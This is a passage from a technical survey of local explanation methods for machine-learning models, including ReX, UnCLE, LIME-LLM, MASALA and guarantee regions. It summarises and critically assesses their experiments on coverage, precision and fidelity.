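| New sentence | "never" is word 2 and "fails" is word 3 | Both words appear | "never" comes right before "fails" |
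|---|---|---|---|
| She never fails in any test | applies | applies | applies |
| My younger brother never fails in any exam | does not apply | applies | applies |
| He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam | does not apply | applies | does not apply |

The last column gives the rule that ReX produces, which covers the longer sentence about the brother and excludes the one that the LSTM labels negative.

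LIME has a similar problem in the earlier "not bad" example. A transformer labels "Bob is not a bad boy" positive and "Bob is a bad boy" negative, but LIME gives both "not" and "bad" high positive scores in the first sentence. ReX gives the highest positive score to the condition that "not" comes before "bad", and gives each word on its own a negative score.

Liu and Zhang make an exception for text explainers that can delete a word by replacing it with an empty string, because their explanations cover shorter inputs to some extent. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME usually deletes words from text, so the exception matters in practice. ELI5, a software library with its own version of LIME, by default counts words or short runs of words wherever they occur. This removes the dependence on length but discards most information about position. ELI5's documentation warns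 that such a surrogate may be too weak for a classifier that responds to a particular word at the beginning of a text.

The assumption is stricter for measurements over time. LIME's official software includes an explainer for recurrent networks that rearranges each sequence into a single table row, with one column for each measurement at each time step. If a recording is one step longer than the row allows, its last reading has no column.

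### Predicates that can move

ReX adds two kinds of predicate to the vocabulary. The first, which Liu and Zhang call one-dimensional, concerns the position of a single feature:

p(z) = 1 if there is a position i such that z_i ∈ ran(x, k) and i op d

Here k identifies a feature of the instance, d is a whole number, and op is one of =, >, <, ≥ and ≤. For example, the LSTM labels "He could solve only the problem" negative, and ReX explains this with the condition that "only" appears at position 2 or later. The condition also covers "She only could solve the problem", which is negative, but excludes "Only he could solve the problem", which Liu and Zhang describe as neutral or positive.

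A two-dimensional predicate concerns the distance between two features:

p(z) = 1 if there are positions i and j such that z_i ∈ ran(x, k), z_j ∈ ran(x, l) and j − i op d

For the first exam sentence, k refers to "never", l refers to "fails", and the condition is j − i = 1. For the second, the condition is j − i ≥ 2. A negative d allows the words to appear in either order.

An ordinary predicate tests one fixed position, but the new predicates test whether a condition holds for at least one position anywhere in the input, so they have a definite value for a sequence of any length.

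The search also causes a problem when a word is repeated. In "He never lies and never fails", the second "never" comes right before "fails", while the first is four places before it. Both of ReX's rules for the exam sentences therefore apply, and they imply opposite predictions.

Liu and Zhang allow at most two features in a predicate, partly because people struggle with relations among more than two. Even with this limit, the definitions above allow 40,950 new predicates for a 20-word sentence, many of them redundant, compared with LIME's 20 ordinary ones. In later experiments, Liu and Zhang considered only words and distances within five positions of each other, which cuts the number to 5,625. They justify this by arguing that distant words have little influence on each other's effect.

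### New samples for the same algorithm

ReX also changes the perturbation distribution, because a larger vocabulary would be of little use if every sample had its words in the original places. The explainer first alters the instance in its usual way, for example by using the language model BERT to find words that fit the context. ReX then deletes any number of words and swaps two of the remaining ones.

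"He never fails in any exam" might become "She never fails in any test", then "never fails in test" after deletion, and finally "fails never in test" after the swap. The target model labels the final string, and the explainer records which predicates are true of it. Here, "never" and "fails" both appear, but "never" no longer comes before "fails". After many samples, the explainer has a table that pairs each sample's true and false predicates with the target model's output.

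The original algorithm then runs unchanged. Anchors searches for a precise rule with wide coverage, and LIME fits its weighted regression. Both treat the new predicates like any others. Liu and Zhang's main claim for ReX is that it works with any explainer that learns from samples described by predicates.

The ReX paper considers shuffling whole sentences or inserting new words, but rejects both because the explainer would run more slowly and a simple surrogate would be harder to fit over the larger space. As a result, ReX never generates an input longer than the instance being explained. Its rule for the first exam sentence also covers "He never fails in any exam because he never takes one", but the explainer has no samples of that length to support applying the rule there.

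### The first experiments

Liu and Zhang first tested ReX on the LSTM, on another recurrent network that detected anomalies in heart recordings, and on DistilBERT. DistilBERT is a compact transformer language model from 2019, here trained to classify sentiment. All three models are small by later standards, and transformers had already replaced recurrent networks for most language tasks.

The sentiment data were 2,210 test sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review excerpts. The heart data contained nine anomalous inputs. For each input, the researchers used ReX's perturbations to generate 10,000 altered copies, then checked how many each explanation covered and how often it implied the target model's output. For LIME, they counted a copy as covered if the surrogate's output was more than 0.1 from zero for sentiment, or more than 0.05 for anomalies. They counted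 the prediction as correct if the output had the right sign.

Each cell below gives the average without ReX and then with it.

| Target model and explainer | Precision | Coverage | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Anchors | 93.5% → 95.8% | 5.1% → 12.3% | 48.3 → 77.2 |
| LSTM, LIME | 75.4% → 80.1% | 10.0% → 46.3% | 24.9 → 42.5 |
| Anomaly network, Anchors | 99.3% → 93.5% | 4.6% → 8.7% | 665.3 → 476.4 |
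| Anomaly network, LIME | 75.3% → 88.1% | 8.2% → 30.7% | 605.2 → 824.2 |
| DistilBERT, Anchors | 91.1% → 94.0% | 5.7% → 14.2% | 63.1 → 86.0 |
| DistilBERT, LIME | 80.1% → 95.6% | 10.0% → 51.1% | 205.5 → 248.3 |

Coverage rose in all six comparisons and precision in five, so ReX mostly avoided the usual trade-off between them. For DistilBERT, coverage also improved across most sentences. The median coverage of a LIME explanation rose from 7.5% to 51.6%, and the tenth percentile from 2.5% to 20.0%. In a random sample of 30 sentences, coverage improved for 28 with Anchors and for 27 with LIME.

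The exception is Anchors on the anomaly network, where precision fell by almost six percentage points. Multiplying the averages suggests that the rules wrongly covered about 0.6% of the altered copies with ReX, compared with 0.03% without it. For a heart monitor, that increase might outweigh the extra coverage. The rules with ReX are shorter, however. In one example, the original Anchors rule required eight consecutive readings to keep their values, whereas the rule with ReX required only two readings with at least three others between them.

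### What the scores can support

The researchers scored the explainers on altered copies drawn from ReX's own perturbation distribution. Explainers with ReX had learned from this kind of input, while the original explainers had learned only from full-length copies, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose that deletion keeps each word with probability one half. Both "never" and "fails" then survive in a quarter of the copies of either exam sentence. But "fails" stays in its original place only if every word before it also survives. Both words survive in place in one out of eight copies of the first sentence, and in one out of 256 copies of the second, where "fails" is word 8. A rule tied to positions would therefore lose nearly all of its coverage on the second sentence, even if the target model ignored position.

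The comparison thus shows that ReX explains shortened and reordered copies of an instance better than explainers that never saw any, but not how often the explanations apply to sentences that other people write. DistilBERT's 14.2% is a share of altered copies of one sentence, many of them ungrammatical. An informative baseline would be an explainer that learns from the same shortened copies but uses only the presence of words, as ELI5 does by default. Liu and Zhang removed either the one-dimensional or the two-dimensional predicates from ReX and found that each type improved LIME's fidelity. Every version of ReX in that test used the new samples, so the test does not separate their effect from that of the larger vocabulary.

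The heart data include only nine anomalous inputs, so the averages could depend on two or three cases. The 10,000 copies per input make each score more accurate but add no new recordings. LIME's results were very uneven, with the tenth percentile of coverage rising only from 6.8% to 6.9% and the ninetieth from 9.8% to 62.7%. Anchors without ReX found no explanation for some of the nine inputs. Nine inputs are enough to show that ReX can help on a numerical sequence, but too few to estimate how much it helps or the size of the fall in Anchors' precision.

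Another weakness of LIME's coverage is that it depends on the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, an input with a surrogate output of 0.06 is not covered, but doubling every weight in the surrogate would raise the output to 0.12 and cover the input without changing any predicted label. Larger outputs could therefore increase coverage even if the explanation were no better. This probably does not account for the whole gain, since effectively lowering the threshold would normally reduce precision, and LIME's precision rose on all three models. The direction of the result is credible, but the fivefold increase for DistilBERT is meaningful only relative to the threshold, and LIME's coverage is not comparable with that of Anchors.

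### Later models and a better score for LIME

The version of ReX that Liu and Zhang published in April 2025 replaced these experiments with larger ones. It added Kernel SHAP and four transformers for sentiment analysis, the newest being Llama 2, from 2023. The researchers also stopped reporting coverage for LIME. They measured its accuracy on all the altered copies and its AUC, which does not depend on a threshold and equals 0.5 for random guessing.

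| Target model | Anchors: precision | Anchors: coverage | LIME: AUC | Kernel SHAP: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.7% → 86.5% | 1.9% → 10.8% | 0.604 → 0.887 | 0.613 → 0.879 |
| BERT | 82.6% → 84.0% | 2.5% → 12.1% | 0.584 → 0.927 | 0.593 → 0.890 |
| T5 | 81.7% → 84.0% | 1.3% → 11.8% | 0.603 → 0.924 | 0.590 → 0.909 |
| GPT-2 | 82.0% → 82.5% | 8.1% → 10.3% | 0.533 → 0.759 | 0.578 → 0.711 |
| Llama 2 | 79.2% → 80.2% | 1.8% → 10.4% | 0.521 → 0.728 | 0.536 → 0.680 |
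| Anomaly network | 90.4% → 89.1% | 4.6% → 8.7% | 0.575 → 0.763 | 0.557 → 0.716 |

The AUC figures largely resolve the objection about LIME's threshold. Without ReX, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the altered copies little better than chance, and adding ReX improved both on every model. The improvement was smaller on GPT-2 and Llama 2. Word pairs may capture less of what these models do, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

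The evaluation still uses ReX's own distribution, and the results depend considerably on it. Anchors' coverage on an LSTM was 5.1% in the first experiments but 1.9% in the second, although both used sentences from the same collection. The later perturbations could swap any two words, whereas the earlier ones swapped only neighbours, which may explain part of the difference. On the anomaly network, which again had nine inputs, precision fell by 1.3 percentage points, less than before.

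Wider coverage also did not make the rules reliable. With ReX, an anchor for Llama 2 covered about a tenth of the altered copies and was wrong on a fifth of those. Its precision was therefore 80%, well below the 95% that Ribeiro and colleagues required under Anchors' own perturbation distribution.

Kernel SHAP's regression yields Shapley values because each feature can be present or absent independently of the others. ReX's predicates are not independent, since "never" cannot come right before "fails" in a sentence without "never". The weights that Kernel SHAP computes for these predicates therefore need not be Shapley values. They may still make a good surrogate, and surrogate quality is what Liu and Zhang measured.

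ReX also reduced error on a task without fixed labels. The researchers had Llama 2 answer 100 questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset and turned its text output into a number that a surrogate could predict. ReX reduced LIME's mean squared error from 0.187 to 0.054 and Kernel SHAP's from 0.069 to 0.028. The best competing method designed for generated text had an error of 0.065.

ReX required little extra computation. On Llama 2, Anchors took 277 seconds per explanation with ReX instead of 613, while LIME took only about two seconds longer because it spent most of its time querying the model.

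### Other ways to account for order

How much ReX can add depends on how strongly the target model responds to order. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) gave language models scrambled expressions and measured how often they recovered the original. When the models had explained an expression well in its normal order, they recovered it 40.2% of the time if two neighbouring pairs remained intact, but only 18.4% of the time if none did. This is evidence that adjacency still affects language models, although recovering an expression is a different task from judging sentiment.

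*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill et al., 2025) measures the effect of a feature's position separately from the effect of its value. It moves the features to different positions, hides some of them, and records how each feature's contribution changes. For each feature, it then reports the average contribution over all positions and the slope of a line showing how the contribution changes as the feature moves later.

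The toy example for OrdShap is a sequence of three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves, in that order. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after the bag and nothing otherwise, and gloves have value only as a left and right pair after the bag. The sequence is therefore worth nothing, and every item's ordinary Shapley value is zero. But if the bag came first, the same items would be worth 9. OrdShap takes other orders into account, so it gives the hats and the bag non-zero scores.

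In hospital records, Kernel SHAP gave a bedside glucose test a high score for predicting the length of a patient's stay. OrdShap attributed most of that score to when the test appeared in the record. Rearranging the sentences of film reviews hardly changed the output of a DistilBERT sentiment model. This doesn't contradict ReX, which deals with words inside a sentence, but the hospital and film review results suggest that a vocabulary of positions is worth its extra length only for some tasks.

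OrdShap scores one sequence and its rearrangements, and does not produce a rule that a reader could apply to a longer or shorter sequence. Hill and colleagues compared OrdShap with LIME and Kernel SHAP but not with ReX.

For time series, *CoLaX* (2026) argues that even the order of local patterns is not enough to explain a prediction, because the same pattern can contribute differently depending on the whole sequence. The method first finds the patterns that matter to a prediction and then interprets them using a summary of the full sequence. ReX's predicates relate at most two points, so they cannot express this dependence.

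### Applying an explanation outside its scope

Liu and Zhang also tested whether ReX helps people predict a model's output. They recruited 19 computer science undergraduates who had taken machine-learning courses but had never used explanation techniques. In each of five tests, participants saw a sentence, the LSTM's prediction, and the rules that Anchors produced with and without ReX. They then predicted the LSTM's output on ten new sentences or answered "I don't know". As in the 2018 user study of Anchors, coverage is the share of sentences for which they made a prediction, and precision is the share of those predictions that were correct.

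| Test | Precision: Anchors | Precision: with ReX | Coverage: Anchors | Coverage: with ReX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6% | 81.2% | 58.0% | 61.9% |
| 2 | 47.4% | 99.4% | 44.0% | 69.5% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 73.9% | 37.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 84.1% | 37.0% | 71.5% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 97.7% | 43.5% | 60.5% |
| Average | 48.3% | 87.3% | 43.9% | 68.8% |

With the original rules, participants did no better than guessing between two labels. In the third test, they were wrong more than four times out of five, so the rule must have led them towards the wrong answer. Together, the two measures imply that participants predicted roughly 22% of the sentences correctly and 22% wrongly with Anchors, compared with 60% correctly and 9% wrongly with ReX.

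Anchors did far worse here than in the 2018 study, in which people who had seen one anchor were right at least 93% of the time. One likely reason is that the new sentences came from ReX's perturbations, which delete and move words. A rule that lists two words without their positions is a poor guide to such sentences.

In the first version of the article, Liu and Zhang report that in 24.8% of all answers, participants applied an original rule to a sentence of a different length when the correct response was "I don't know". If "all answers" includes the "I don't know" responses, these errors make up more than half of the predictions that participants attempted with Anchors. The published version omits the 24.8% figure.

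"Misuse" is a harsh word for this behaviour, because the rule that participants saw contained two words and no mention of length. Someone who did not know how Anchors generates its samples could not have discovered the length limit, so it was natural to apply the rule to any sentence with both words.

The improvement is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study is narrow. It covers 19 students from one discipline, five sentences and one LSTM. Participants who saw both rules for a sentence may also have carried information from one to the other. Overgeneralising from such samples is common in this field. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviewed 220 papers with user studies and found that in most of them the conclusions extended far beyond the people tested.

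The credit score interviews described earlier help explain why people go beyond an explanation's scope. Xuan and colleagues found that participants usually read the displayed information correctly, then filled gaps with assumptions about how the explanation worked. Four of the nine thought a feature's negative contribution showed how the score would respond if the feature's value changed. Seven were shown the smallest set of changes that would alter the outcome, and assumed that the features in it were the most important for the original score.

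Showing participants more explanations did not correct these errors. When they saw three kinds side by side, they tended to rely on the one they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation also left many misreadings uncorrected, because it did not tell people why the first explanation could not answer their question.

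Xuan and colleagues therefore built a second chatbot, which states an explanation's limits before offering an alternative. For instance, if a user tries to judge a feature's importance from a curve, the chatbot explains that the curve shows how the score responds when only that feature changes, then gives the user a chart of feature importance. In their online study, this made people significantly better at recognising what they could not learn from an explanation.

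ReX instead includes one of the limits in the explanation. A student who reads that "never" must come right before "fails" can see that the rule does not apply to the sentence about missed lectures, without knowing anything about sampling. The rule still does not show that the explainer learned it only from copies no longer than the original sentence, or that in the later experiments ReX's rules for an LSTM were wrong on about one in seven of the altered copies they covered.

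## Concepts and rewritten text in explanations of language models

With ReX, a rule no longer depends on fixed positions, but its conditions still refer to words from the instance. A condition on "never" and "fails" cannot cover "She passed every test", even if a sentiment model treats that sentence the same way as the instance. To cover both sentences, an explanation needs conditions that different wordings can meet, and the explainer needs samples in which those conditions change. Masking words rarely produces such samples, so some explainers use a generative model to write them. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) applied this idea earlier to images, in a version of LIME where a generative model fills the removed regions with plausible content.

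### Concepts as the vocabulary

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Attribution*, replace the words in an explainer's vocabulary with concepts. In their framework, UnCLE, a predicate checks for a concept, however the text expresses it:

p_i(z) = 1 if z has concept i, and 0 otherwise

For film reviews, a language model proposes concepts that a professional critic might associate with sentiment, such as an exciting plot, believable characters, a confusing structure or an original story. The explainer samples a string of ones and zeros, one digit per concept, and a second language model turns the string into text. For 1100, the text should convey an exciting plot and believable characters but not a confusing structure or an original story, perhaps "A gripping story about people you might meet on any street". The target model labels the sentence, and the explainer records the label with the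 string.

LIME, Kernel SHAP and Anchors then run unchanged on the strings, as they do in ReX. LORE also runs unchanged on them, fitting a decision tree that provides both a rule for the prediction and the changes that would reverse it. A concept rule might be that reviews with an exciting plot and believable characters are positive, which can apply to a review that shares no words with the original.

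The published prompt calls for a sentence "similar to a given sentence", but its template has blanks only for the dataset and the concepts. The generated text therefore need not resemble the original instance in anything except its concepts.

This wider reach comes with less detail. With four concepts, a surrogate can distinguish only 16 kinds of review, and it gives the same output for every review of one kind. Kernel SHAP's scores still add up to a single total, but the model can make different predictions for two reviews with the same concepts, so the total cannot match both. Applying a rule also requires judgement, because two readers may disagree about whether a review describes an exciting plot, while anyone can check whether it contains "superb".

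### What the coverage figures measure

Liu and colleagues tested UnCLE on 14 combinations of target model and dataset. In four of them, a BERT classifier or the language model DeepSeek-V3 labelled film reviews or fake news. On these four, Anchors covered 3.4% to 4.7% of samples with its usual vocabulary and 22.8% to 24.5% with concepts. On Qwen2.5-VL, which answered yes-or-no questions about pictures, coverage rose from 10.5% to 21.8% and precision from 75.4% to 93.1%. Across all 14 combinations, Anchors gained an average of 11.2 percentage points in coverage and 13.0 in precision, while LORE gained 9.5 and 10.6.

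These comparisons are fairer than the ones for ReX in that Liu and colleagues scored both versions on the original explainers' altered copies, so the concept version did not have the advantage of familiar samples. Part of the gain probably comes from rules with fewer conditions.

Like the earlier tests of Anchors and ReX, this experiment measures coverage on altered copies of a review, not on reviews by other people. An UnCLE explanation can apply to a text with entirely different words, but the experiment does not measure how often this happens or how precise the explanation is on such texts. A direct test would label the concepts in a set of independent reviews and then apply each rule to them.

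For LIME and Kernel SHAP, the researchers removed the features with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the original output fell. With concepts as features, the average fall was 16.4 percentage points larger for LIME and 15.1 points larger for Kernel SHAP. This is weaker evidence of a better explanation, because removing one of four concepts may alter a whole sentence, while removing one word leaves the rest in place.

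UnCLE also did better than two earlier concept-based methods for text, TBM and LACOAT, at predicting whether the target model would give a new sample the same output as the instance. With its attributions, rules and counterfactuals combined, UnCLE was right for 87.3% to 92.6% of samples, compared with 75.4% to 82.4% for TBM and 65.8% to 75.2% for LACOAT. This time the samples came from concept-level changes, the kind UnCLE learns from. The comparison also lacks a constant baseline, which would score well if most samples kept the original output.

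In a user study, 18 graduate students predicted whether an image classifier would keep its label on altered versions of a picture. When they said it would, they were right 72.0% of the time with concept rules from Anchors and 63.9% of the time with concept scores from another method. The new pictures were again edits of the original, so the study does not show whether people can apply a concept rule to an unrelated input.

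### Filling the gaps in masked text

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps words as the vocabulary and changes only the samples. When LIME deletes words, "The movie was bad" may become "movie bad". The target model learned from natural text, so its output on such a fragment may reveal little about how it treats real sentences. The problem is worst for a classifier that judges grammar, because deleting words can introduce new errors when the goal is to find the existing one.

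Like LIME, LIME-LLM draws a mask that marks each word 1 or 0. A language model must then keep the words marked 1 unchanged and replace those marked 0 with new text. Each mask produces exactly one text. Mihaila and colleagues contrast this with LLiMe, a 2025 explainer in which a language model paraphrases freely. A paraphrase can change syntax, tone and vocabulary together, and a linear surrogate then cannot separate their effects on the output.

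Each explanation uses 20 samples by default. In ten of them, the language model must fill the gaps so that the predicted label stays the same. In the other ten, it must push the text towards a different label, and the prompt forbids replacing important masked words with synonyms, such as "terrible" with "poor".

LIME-LLM still uses LIME's regression as the surrogate, which records only whether the original word is present, so a word's weight depends on whether the instructions ask for replacements that keep the label or reverse it. Suppose that a model gives "The film was terrible" a 0.95 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.90 if "dreadful" replaces "terrible", and to 0.05 if "wonderful" does. The weight of "terrible" would be about 0.05 if all the replacements kept the label, 0.90 if all of them reversed it, and 0.475 with equal numbers of each. When LIME-LLM tries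 to reverse the label, it also masks words that already seem important more often, so the final weights may partly reflect that initial estimate of importance.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers, using 50 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets. SST-2 contains film-review sentences, HateXplain contains hateful and offensive posts, and the CoLA examples are ungrammatical sentences. The table gives the AUC for ranking the words that human annotators considered important above the other words.

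| Explainer | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on every dataset, but noisy samples cannot fully explain why LIME scores so low. Noise would move LIME's scores towards 0.5, the score expected from a random ranking. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.664 on HateXplain and 0.745 on CoLA, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. Something systematic, perhaps the treatment of positive and negative weights, must have put the important words near the bottom of LIME's ranking. The comparison with SHAP is more informative, and LIME-LLM's advantage there is between 0.05 and 0.15.

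The test measures agreement with people rather than fidelity to the target model. If a classifier relied on a director's name, an accurate explanation would rank that name first and score lower as a result. For SST-2 and CoLA, the annotators checked rationales drafted by a language model, so the reference may partly reflect what such models tend to mark as important.

LIME-LLM makes the neighbourhood more realistic but does not widen coverage, because its weights are still assigned to the words of one sentence. Mihaila and colleagues describe the result as an approximation around individual inputs.

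### What is local to one prompt

So far the target model has returned a label or a probability. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) identifies two further difficulties when the model generates text: the output is not a number, and the input may be long. An explainer can use whole sentences or other parts of the prompt as features, but it also needs a way to score the output.

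The choice is easy when there is one right answer. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, had two models complete "3+2=". Before the query they placed at most one of seven instruction texts and any subset of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. They ran all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 possible prompts. The score was the probability of "5" divided by its probability after the query alone, so the query alone scores 1.

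A linear surrogate accounted for 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B. Its intercept, which is its prediction for the bare query at the centre of the sample, was 1.604 for Mistral and 3.324 for GPT-OSS. Both predictions were wrong, even though the sample included every combination. The instruction "Pretend you're a math expert" had a coefficient of +0.045 for Mistral and −3.057 for GPT-OSS, so its effect on one model did not predict its effect on the other. Neither coefficient applies to a different sum.

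Explanations of open-ended output are narrower still. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) adapted LIME to find which sentences of a prompt led to one chosen sentence of the response. This version removes random sentences from the prompt, has the target model write a new response each time, and measures how closely that response matches the chosen sentence. The measure, BERTScore, compares words by their meaning in context, so a paraphrase can still score well. A regression then gives each prompt sentence a weight.

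Such a weight depends on the prompt, the model's response and the sentence the user selected from it. Choosing another output sentence changes the scores and requires a new regression. The neighbourhood also includes prompts that differ greatly from the original. With the kernel that Rezaee and colleagues use, a 15-sentence prompt that has lost half its sentences still counts about a quarter as much as the intact prompt.

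One test of LIME explanations used biographies that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from lists of facts. When the model received only the facts that LIME had selected, the new biography supported the sentence being explained with an average score of 0.659 out of 1. When it received everything except those facts, the score was still 0.529. The gap of 0.131 is larger than the −0.244 for randomly selected facts, but small. One reason is that a language model can write plausible text without the selected facts. There is no record of which facts the model used, so a change in its output is the best available evidence.

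LIME needs up to 1,000 queries for each prompt. Rezaee and colleagues' method trains a network on 20,000 responses to many prompts, and the network can then explain a new prompt of the same type without querying the target model. The method's gap on the same test was 0.108, slightly below LIME's. The network is reusable, but each explanation still scores the sentences of one prompt.

### The generator's habits

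An explainer that uses generated text describes how the target model responds to another model's writing. Fluent sentences avoid the equivalent of impossible census records, but they may still differ from the texts that the target model receives in practice. UnCLE's prompt, for example, asks for a single sentence of 5 to 20 words. If the generator also writes in a gloomier tone whenever it leaves out an exciting plot, the surrogate will attribute the tone's effect to the plot.

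Liu and colleagues checked whether the generated samples had the requested concepts. DeepSeek-V3 met the requirements in 94.7% to 98.1% of cases on four text datasets, and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B in 91.3% to 92.4%. On two of the datasets, GPT-4o both proposed the concepts and judged whether the samples had them, so the check there was not fully independent. Concepts can also be loose. One worked example in the prompt counts a sentence that mentions a "silly and crude storyline" as describing an exciting plot.

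More importantly, the check does not show that everything else stayed the same. In half of the text experiments, DeepSeek-V3 was also the target model, so it was classifying its own writing. When Liu and colleagues explained BERT's film-review predictions, the accuracy of the explanations was 92.6% with DeepSeek-V3 as the generator and 90.3% with Qwen2.5 7B. They suggest combining several generators to reduce the bias of any one.

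LIME-LLM is more sensitive to this choice. On SST-2, its AUC was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-4.1 it was only 0.578, a loss of more than half of its advantage over random ranking. A generator may also refuse to write the samples. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, and Mihaila and colleagues say this is probably because safety filters blocked toxic paraphrases.

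Getting a similar score with a different generator only partly answers the objection. Two explanations can be equally accurate on average and still disagree about which concept or word matters, and different language models may share the same tendencies. Scoring a surrogate on texts written by people would test both how realistic it is and how widely it applies, but neither group reports such a test.

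## One explanation for a region

The explainers described so far all start from one instance. Other methods start from a region of inputs. Some measure how far a surrogate stays accurate, some give every input in a region the same feature scores, and some merge many local explanations into one set of rules.

### Regions that follow the model

LIME applies the same kernel width to every instance. In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) argue that no single width can suit every instance. If the neighbourhood is too large, the surrogate misses curves in the target model's output, and if it is too small, the surrogate fits minor irregularities. They tested this with CHILLI, a variant of LIME whose samples follow the training data near the instance. They explained 20 predictions of how long aircraft engines would last, using five widths, and the width that gave the most accurate explanation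 varied between predictions. This is consistent with the 200-fold range of best widths that Gaudel and colleagues found for s-LIME.

MASALA finds its regions before it explains anything. For each feature, it plots the target model's predictions on the training data against that feature and divides the axis into stretches where the relationship is roughly linear. It does this by fitting a small regression around each point, then grouping points that have similar coefficients, feature values and numbers of neighbours. Stretches that are too narrow or hold too few points merge with a neighbouring one. To explain an instance x, MASALA selects the training records

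D(x) = {z : z is in the same stretch as x for every feature}

and fits a linear regression to the target model's predictions for them. The region is therefore a box, and all instances in the same box receive the same surrogate.

Looking at one feature at a time can hide interactions. For example, the earlier two-branch model returns X1 when Z is at most 0 and X3 otherwise. Its average output is zero on both sides of Z = 0, so the plot against Z is flat and MASALA would put a boundary there only by chance. A surrogate fitted to equal numbers of records from both branches would have coefficients of about 0.5 for X1 and X3, which is wrong for both branches.

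Anwar and colleagues measured the gap between the surrogate and the target model at each of 20 instances and averaged the results. For the engine data, the average gap was 35.9 with MASALA, compared with 60.5 for CHILLI and 67.0 for LIME, each at its best width. For the second target model, a recurrent network that predicted air temperature at Heathrow Airport, MASALA's average gap was 0.50 degrees, but the gaps for LIME at a width of 0.1 and CHILLI at 0.01 rounded to zero. LIME's explanations at that width varied considerably between runs, whereas MASALA's were identical because it uses no random sampling.

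This is good evidence that the best region differs between instances, but weak evidence that MASALA finds that region. A small gap at the instance does not show that the surrogate is accurate elsewhere in the box, and identical explanations can all be wrong.

### Boxes with a guarantee

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, take an existing surrogate g and search directly for the largest box around the instance in which g agrees with the target model f. The box has a lower bound l_d and an upper bound u_d for each feature, so a reader can check whether an input is inside it by comparing each feature's value with its two bounds. An anchor rule also defines the region where it applies, but it gives the same prediction throughout that region, while a surrogate's output can vary inside its box.

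An input is faithful if |f(x) − g(x)| < ε, where the user chooses the tolerance ε. The purity of a box is the share of faithful inputs among points spread evenly through it, which makes it precision under a uniform distribution. The task is to

maximise (u₁ − l₁) × … × (u_D − l_D) subject to purity ≥ ρ

over boxes that contain the instance and stay within the range of the data. Here D is the number of features.

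For the two-branch model, if the instance has Z = −1 and the surrogate is g = X1, the box covers the whole range of X1 and X3 but ends close to Z = 0. This limit shows that Z matters, although Kernel SHAP gave Z a score of zero.

To check a candidate box, the explainer draws random points from it and accepts the box only if all are faithful. For 99% purity and 99% confidence, a single test needs 459 points, because a box with 99% purity would pass only 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1%, of the time. The search runs many tests, so each one uses more points to keep the overall chance of a false guarantee below 1%.

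Finding the largest box is much harder than checking one. Havasi and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of ways to choose half of the features. There are 252 ways to do this for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. For the proof, they construct many possible target models that differ in such small areas that one query can rule out at most one of them.

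Their algorithm looks for a large box instead of the largest one. It first finds an interval for each feature while holding the others at the instance's values. It then combines features into larger groups, adding one at a time and searching only within the bounds it has already found. The search can therefore miss the largest box when a bound would need to widen as more features vary. If a test finds an unfaithful point, the algorithm looks for a new box that excludes it.

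### How large the guaranteed boxes are

Havasi and colleagues first tested whether the boxes can be used to detect a misleading surrogate. They compared linear surrogates that gave zero weight to an important feature with two target models, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. On all five datasets, the boxes extended much further along that feature for the model that ignored it. But the researchers had kept only instances where the surrogate matched the model that used the feature over at most 30% of the feature's range, so short boxes for that model were almost guaranteed. It is more informative that the algorithm usually found long boxes when the surrogate was right, with one clear exception on the Boston housing data.

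They also compared the boxes with two simpler kinds of region, a sphere around the instance and a box that grew one side at a time until it failed the test. The table gives results for linear surrogates of random forests. It shows the size of the regions as the side length, in standard deviations, of a cube with their average log volume.

| Dataset (features) | Sphere | Growing box | Their algorithm |
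|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4) | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Boston housing (13) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

On the Boston data, the algorithm's box had about 800,000 times the volume of the growing box, but its sides were less than three times as long. Volume ratios exaggerate differences when there are many features. Volume is also a poor measure of coverage, since much of a large box may contain no real inputs.

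A test on artificial data comes closer to measuring coverage. The researchers generated five clusters of points and measured how much of the instance's own cluster each region contained. With ten features, their boxes contained 53% of the cluster, compared with 14% for the growing box and 0.5% for the sphere. When the target model was a neural network instead of a random forest, their boxes contained 32%.

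In these comparisons, a surrogate counted as faithful if it predicted the same class as the target model, even if their probabilities were far apart, so the guarantee is mainly about the label. It also holds for points spread evenly through the box, but real inputs could be concentrated in the 1% where the surrogate may fail. The measured purity was around 99.99%, so the average risk is small, but it could matter for a particular group of people.

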